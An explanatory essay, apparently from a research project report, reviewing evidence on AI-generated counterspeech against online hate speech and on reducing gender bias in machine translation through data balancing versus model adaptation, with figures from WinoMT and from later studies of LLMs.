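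The gap between the means comes largely from a minority of bad replies. The median depends only on the replies in the middle of the ranking, so how bad the worst ones are doesn't affect it. Suppose 24 of the system's replies were as good as the charity's and the other six scored 1.2 points lower. The mean would fall by 6 × 1.2 / 30 = 0.24, the difference Weisz found, while the median would hardly move. The real ratings were distributed roughly like this, with most of the system's replies between 3 and 4 and a second cluster between 2 and 2.5. None of the charity's replies averaged below 2.5.

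The worst reply, which scored 1.89, answered a claim that people with Down's syndrome are a problem because they can't work. The system wrote that many of them can work but "just don't want to do it", which replaces one prejudice with another. The mean is more relevant for a charity that posts replies under its own name, because the damage from one reply like this could outweigh the good from a dozen adequate ones.

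Two things weaken the comparison with human experts. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. The charity's replies were also partly machine-made. Twenty of its experts wrote an initial set, and the dataset's creators then used a language model to generate more pairs, which experts reviewed and edited. So the test partly compared one model's raw output with another model's corrected output. It supports Weisz's own recommendation that a person check each reply before posting it.

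### Do replies change what people do?

The raters judged whether a reply was good, but no hateful user received one. Björn Ross and co-authors compared several ways of generating counterspeech and found that people's preferences followed the quality of a reply, not how effective they thought it would be. Only an experiment on real users can show whether the replies work.

The observational evidence is encouraging but inconclusive. Joshua Garland and colleagues analysed 180,000 political conversations from four years of German Twitter. Weisz reports that more counterspeech was associated with less hate speech and with further counterspeech later. But this may be partly because people speak up more readily where hate speech is already declining.

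In an experiment published in 2021, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. Replies that appealed to empathy led users to delete more of their old hateful tweets and to write fewer new ones over the next four weeks. The effects were small, at 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings, which Benesch and colleagues had recommended, had no consistent effect.

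Language models then made it possible to tailor each reply to the post. Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel tested this on X with 2,664 users in *Generative AI May Backfire for Counterspeech* (2024). Some users got a reply that a model had tailored to their post, others got a generic prewritten message, and a control group got nothing. Half of each kind of reply appealed to empathy and half warned of consequences. The generic warning significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have made some users' behaviour worse.

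This experiment is the most relevant evidence on automation, and its results are discouraging for the project. They also conflict with Hangartner's study over which strategy works, so neither experiment justifies a general rule. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but better writing may not help, because the generic warning worked better than replies that engaged with what the user had written. Perhaps a tailored reply invites an argument, while a standard warning resembles an official notice.

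Models can change minds in other settings. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, cite experiments in which an AI system shifted specific beliefs, including belief in conspiracy theories, by responding to each person's own arguments. But those participants had agreed to a conversation, which is very different from being publicly rebuked by a stranger just after posting abuse.

### Should a machine do it?

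An AI agent can now search a platform for hateful posts, answer each one and keep arguing for as long as the other person does. In 2021 the project considered full automation not yet possible, and Darwin College Cambridge's *Darwin and Conflict* described research on generating counterspeech as "still in its infancy". In Ross's comparison, ChatGPT gave the most consistently good results, though it was sometimes repetitive, and current models are far more capable.

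Finding the right posts to answer is still a problem. If an agent used a classifier as imprecise as those tested on Twitter and answered every flagged post, most of the people it rebuked would have said nothing hateful. Falsely accusing them in public would be worse than blurring their posts unnecessarily.

The best reason to automate counterspeech is the burden it places on people. Members of targeted groups are among those most likely to engage in it, and Rieger and Haim point out that doing it for long takes a heavy emotional toll. Anyone can reply, as Ullmann says, but the people with the most reason to reply are also the most at risk. Counterspeakers can ease the burden by working together. Most volunteers at the Dangerous Speech Project's *First International Counterspeakers Workshop* were meeting fellow counterspeakers for the first time, and several found it deeply moving. In Schweizer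 Monat, Alkiviadou describes #jagärhär, a Swedish initiative that became the international #iamhere and mobilises tens of thousands of people to enter comment sections full of hate together.

A machine can answer far more posts than volunteers can. But if bystanders matter because they learn from replies what other people will tolerate, they learn very little from a machine's reply. A thousand objections from one program don't show that even one person objects. Concealing that a program wrote the replies deceives the readers they are meant to influence, who may trust genuine replies less once they find out. People who post hate speech can automate too. Rieger and Haim warn of coordinated AI personas that flood the internet with fabricated content, and readers would learn nothing about public opinion from a thread in which two sets of bots argue.

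Rieger and Haim therefore favour collaboration, in which AI supplies facts and emotional support and a person decides what to say. Weisz had proposed much the same, with suggested replies that users could edit before posting. This answers most of the objection about authenticity, provided that users do edit the replies. If most of them post the first suggestion unchanged, the thread will contain identical replies under real people's names. In the talk *Designing Counter Strategies against Online Harms*, Ullmann (2025) presented a generator designed to produce diverse replies. This would reduce the repetition, but it would still be unclear whose opinion the replies express.

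Voice assistants are an easier case, because someone who directs a sexist or racist remark at one usually knows that a machine is answering, and there is usually no audience to mislead. The workshop's organisers noted that Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were reporting more verbal abuse of Siri, Cortana and Alexa. The assistant has to respond somehow, and Weisz's test of the unchanged DialoGPT shows how badly a model can respond when it hasn't been trained to do so.

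## Gender bias in translation: adapting the model or balancing the data

An English speaker can mention "the doctor" without revealing the doctor's gender, but a Spanish translator has to choose between *el doctor* and *la doctora*. Often another word in the sentence shows which is correct. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. A translation system may still write *el doctor*, because most of the doctors in the text it learned from were men.

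The project's members asked how far engineers can remove social bias from language systems, and they studied gender bias in translation in the most detail.

### The WinoMT test

The standard test is WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced it by combining two existing collections. Each sentence mentions two people, usually by occupation, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. That person is a man in 1,826 sentences, a woman in 1,822 and of unspecified gender in 240. After a system translates the sentences, a program finds the word for that person in each translation and records its grammatical gender. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the program 87% of the time, and with each other 90% of the time.

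Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translation gives the person the right gender. A second measure, ΔG, is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. A third, ΔS, is the score on stereotypical roles, such as female nurses, minus the score on unstereotypical ones, such as male receptionists. ΔS can mislead, because a system that translates everyone as male is right about half the time on both kinds of role and so gets a ΔS near zero.

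In 2019, Google Translate's accuracy in translating gender was 59.4% in German, 53.1% in Spanish and 39.6% in Italian. All four commercial systems, including Google Translate, were more accurate for stereotypical gender roles in every language tested.

### The case for balancing the data

The obvious remedy is to correct the training data. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI said that developers should deal with biases in a dataset before training on it, and British government guidance was similar. A model picks up associations from its examples and sometimes exaggerates them. If engineers correct a finished model, they fix only the faults they thought to look for. Balanced data could stop the model from learning biased associations at all, even in kinds of sentence that no test covers, and would benefit every later model trained on it.

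Engineers can balance data by deleting sentences until men and women appear equally often, by duplicating sentences about the underrepresented gender, or by adding gender-swapped copies, such as "She is a doctor" for "He is a doctor". Swapping has worked for programs that handle only English. It is harder in translation because every swap must also be made in the other language, where articles and adjectives may have to change too.

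### Why the Cambridge researchers disagreed

Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021) argued in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation* that this is the wrong remedy for translation. The project produced the article, and the project's foundation paid for it.

Their argument starts from the skew in the data. Ullmann examined a 5% sample of 17.2 million English–German sentence pairs and found "he" 38,990 times and "she" 11,068 times. The masculine *Arzt* appeared 853 times as a translation of "doctor" and the feminine *Ärztin* 35 times, although 45.5% of doctors in Germany were women in 2014. (*Arzt* was 38 times as common according to the article, but these counts give about 24.) Part of the gap arises because German often uses the masculine for doctors in general.

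The next premise is that society may benefit from systems less biased than the people whose text they learn from. Tomalin and colleagues call this assumption a "cautious" technological utopianism, and compare such systems to speed cameras, which encourage better driving without forcing anyone to slow down. The premise is their reply to the possible objection that data which reflect society accurately are unbiased, so balancing them would introduce a bias. They admit that they have no evidence that less sexist software makes people less sexist. But they hardly need the premise for the sentence about the doctor and the nurse, since changing a woman into a man is a mistranslation whatever its effect on society. It matters when the original leaves gender open and the system has to choose.

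They then argue that nobody can balance the data by hand. One person spending five seconds on each of about 34.5 million sentences would need five and a half years of nonstop work.

Data can be balanced automatically, but this worked badly in their experiments. They measured general quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of a human translation. The original German system had a BLEU of 42.7 and a WinoMT accuracy of 60.1%. Deleting unbalanced sentences and retraining lowered BLEU to 38.2 and accuracy to 47.9%. Duplication raised accuracy slightly, to 62.0%, but lowered BLEU to 40.4. Gender-swapping lowered both, BLEU to 41.1 and accuracy to 59.1%.

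Tomalin and colleagues conclude from this, and from the success of adaptation (described below), that balancing the data first is "practically unfeasible" and "methodologically undesirable" for some systems. They consider a general ethical rule requiring it superficial, because following the rule can produce worse translations that are hardly less biased.

The balancing experiments are the weak part of the argument because they tested crude methods. The program that deleted sentences counted gendered words only in English, so it treated "engineers say" as neutral even though the German translation uses the masculine *Ingenieure*. In the gender-swapping experiment, the original biased system translated the swapped sentences, which reintroduced its bias into the data. More careful methods might work better, although the difficulty of balancing data well is part of the paper's argument.

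### Adapting a model with 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne (2020) took the alternative approach in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*. The paper was engineering work by the project's co-investigator and a colleague, with money from EPSRC, Britain's public funder of engineering research. They left the training data unchanged and fine-tuned the finished model, as Weisz later did for counterspeech. They treated text without gender bias as a domain, like medicine or law, to which a general model can adapt.

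The fine-tuning set had 388 sentences, two for each of 194 occupations, all in the form "The [profession] finished [his/her] work". A translation system translated them into German, Spanish and Hebrew, and people checked the translations. Fine-tuning took minutes on one processor.

The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a narrow set of new examples changes the parameters it needs for everything else. When Saunders and Byrne trained the German model until it had fully learned the 388 sentences, its accuracy rose to 85.3%, but its BLEU score fell from 42.7 to 36.5. Stopping earlier limited this drop, and they also tried two other remedies.

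Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to the original model:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

L(θ) is the ordinary training error on the new sentences. θⱼ is the current value of parameter j, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original, biased model. Fⱼ estimates how much the original model depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty therefore keeps important parameters close to their original values while letting training change unimportant ones freely.

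Lattice rescoring uses both models. The original model first translates "the doctor" as *der Arzt*. A program then looks up the other gendered forms of each word, here *die* and *Ärztin*, and builds a lattice, which is a network of all the possible combinations. The adapted model chooses the most probable path through it. Because the adapted model can change only the gender of words, the rest of the translation stays largely intact.

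Each cell below gives WinoMT accuracy and then BLEU, which Saunders and Byrne measured on separate, general texts.

| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned on original and gender-swapped data | 64.0% / 42.5 | 52.8% / 27.7 | 48.3% / 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
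| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences, fully trained | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences with EWC | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
| Original model, rescored by the fully trained one | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |

Rescoring gave the best compromise in German and Spanish. It helped less in Hebrew, probably because the original Hebrew model had learned from only 185,000 sentence pairs and often failed to produce the right noun in any gender. Rescoring also works on other companies' systems, because it needs only their translations. It raised Google Translate's accuracy in German from 59.4% to 80.0%.

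These results leave open whether adaptation beats balancing. Tomalin and colleagues compared retraining on automatically altered data with fine-tuning on hand-checked data, so both the method and the quality of the examples differed. When Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned on automatically swapped data, accuracy rose by only about four points in German and fell in Hebrew, so most of the gain seems to come from having reliable examples. The 388 sentences are also a balanced dataset, though a very small one used last in training. Other researchers have continued to use swapped data, as in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023).

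### The other person in the sentence

Within months, the same group found a more serious problem. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) used a WinoMT sentence in which a developer argued with a designer "because she did not like the design". WinoMT checks only whether the developer is translated as a woman. Saunders and colleagues also checked the translation of the designer, whose gender the original sentence doesn't give.

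After adaptation, this second person took the pronoun's gender more often, by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish, and matched the pronoun more often than the person it actually referred to. The model had apparently learned to apply the pronoun's gender to everyone in the sentence, which raised its WinoMT score. This happened because the 388 sentences mention only one person each, so a model cannot learn from them whom a pronoun refers to.

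Saunders and colleagues largely solved this by training the model on sentences about two people of different genders, with a tag after each English occupation to mark the person's gender. Accuracy was then 77.4% in German and 80.6% in Spanish, and the second person's gender hardly shifted. But without the tags, the model was less accurate than the original. When a language model assigned the tags based on the pronouns, accuracy was 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish.

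Tomalin and colleagues cite this follow-up for its tags but don't mention its finding about the second person in each sentence. This omission matters more than the crudeness of the balancing experiments because, without that finding, their main evidence for adaptation overstates how well the adapted model interpreted the sentences.

### Whose idea of balance?

Somebody also has to choose the trusted examples. Saunders and Byrne took their occupations from a list based on American labour statistics and paired each one with both a man and a woman. This is a judgement about what a fair translator should expect, and a different group might have chosen differently. But anyone can read 388 sentences in an afternoon and object to them, which is impossible with 17 million. Tomalin and colleagues could have made more of this advantage of adaptation.

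The small size also limits what the examples can correct. In Ullmann's sample, the adjectives that most often described "girl" included "naked" and "hot", and sentences about an engineer finishing her work don't address that. Tomalin and colleagues also acknowledge that the set is balanced only between men and women. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne tried adding invented gender-neutral endings for Spanish and German, since neither language has a widely accepted set. With tags, the best systems used these endings correctly for 56.5% of people in Spanish and 27.3% in German.

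Sentences that don't specify gender are harder still, because there may be no correct gender to restore. Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she", so choosing between them without further context is a guess. In February 2020 Google Translate turned two Finnish sentences into "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse", which Tomalin and colleagues interpreted as an overcorrection after public criticism. Five years later, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered both sentences together into Google Translate and DeepL, which made the doctor male and the nurse female (*A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, 2025).

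It is also unclear whether adaptation removes bias or hides it. Tomalin and colleagues criticise an older method, which adjusted the numbers that represent each word, citing a study that called it "lipstick on a pig" because the stereotypes could still be detected. Their own method is open to the same objection, because EWC keeps the model close to its biased original and rescoring leaves the original unchanged. Adaptation did do more than teach vocabulary, since German accuracy still reached 71.2% when Saunders and Byrne removed every occupation that also appears in WinoMT from the fine-tuning set. A correct translation is enough for a doctor whom the system would otherwise have called a man. But hidden associations could resurface in sentences unlike the test, and the Cambridge experiments did not measure gender accuracy in ordinary text. BLEU scores would barely change, since a wrong gender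 often affects only an article and a noun.

### Large language models

General language models now do much of the translating, but gender bias persists. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of translation from English into Italian. A model scored on a pair of sentences only if it got the person's gender right in both the "he" version and the "she" version. Llama 2, a general model, scored on 13.1% of pairs. The figure was 12.3% after further training on text that included translations, but instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of tasks done well, raised it to 36.7%. An older system built for translation scored 38.5%.

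Instruction tuning also reduced the masculine default. When the English text used "they", the share of gendered translations that were masculine fell from about 85% to 75%. Accuracy for women rose from 23.3% to 52.0%, but accuracy for men fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. Manna and colleagues could not tell which part of the tuning helped.

Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Stronger models seem to be much better at using context. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from languages without gendered pronouns, such as Persian and Turkish. GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89.3% of the sentences where it could be deduced, but scored only 36.0% over the whole test. The other sentences left gender open, and GPT-4 got almost none of them right, partly because the expected answer was the stilted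 pronoun "one", as in "One is helpful and kind". In contexts of leadership and professional success, GPT-4 chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

Zahraei and Emami also effectively repeated the Cambridge approach by fine-tuning a much smaller model on a few thousand examples. The model reached 87.6%, with a slight loss of general quality, and much of its lead over GPT-4 must come from having learned to write "one".

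Tests on ordinary text gave similar results. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on translating sentences from the European Parliament. The models could recognise when a sentence left gender open but did not consistently produce a neutral translation. People also find it hard to agree on neutral wording. When three professionals rewrote the same sentences neutrally, they all chose the same wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) also found that systems overused the masculine in natural sentences. One Italian translation in the article addresses the same person with a feminine adjective and then a masculine one.

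Newer models differ widely in how they stereotype, at least outside translation. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) measured how often models linked a stereotyped phrase to the opposite gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.31 for feminine phrases and 0.01 for masculine ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar scores for both kinds, but these were only about 0.1, so the models still stereotyped.

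The choice that Tomalin and colleagues posed in 2021 has changed somewhat. Developers train language models on enormous and often undisclosed collections of text, which outsiders cannot balance, and then routinely fine-tune them on chosen examples. In practice, developers have largely settled on adaptation, for reasons that have little to do with gender. The argument about balance now applies to the fine-tuning examples, which are few enough to check, though companies don't always publish them.

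Users can also tell the model in the prompt who is a woman, or ask for neutral wording, an option neither side considered in 2021. This suits a translator who knows the doctor's gender, but someone who can't read the target language may never notice that the system chose one. Google Translate and DeepL show both a masculine and a feminine version of some simple sentences, but a realistic sentence about several people can have more than ten versions.
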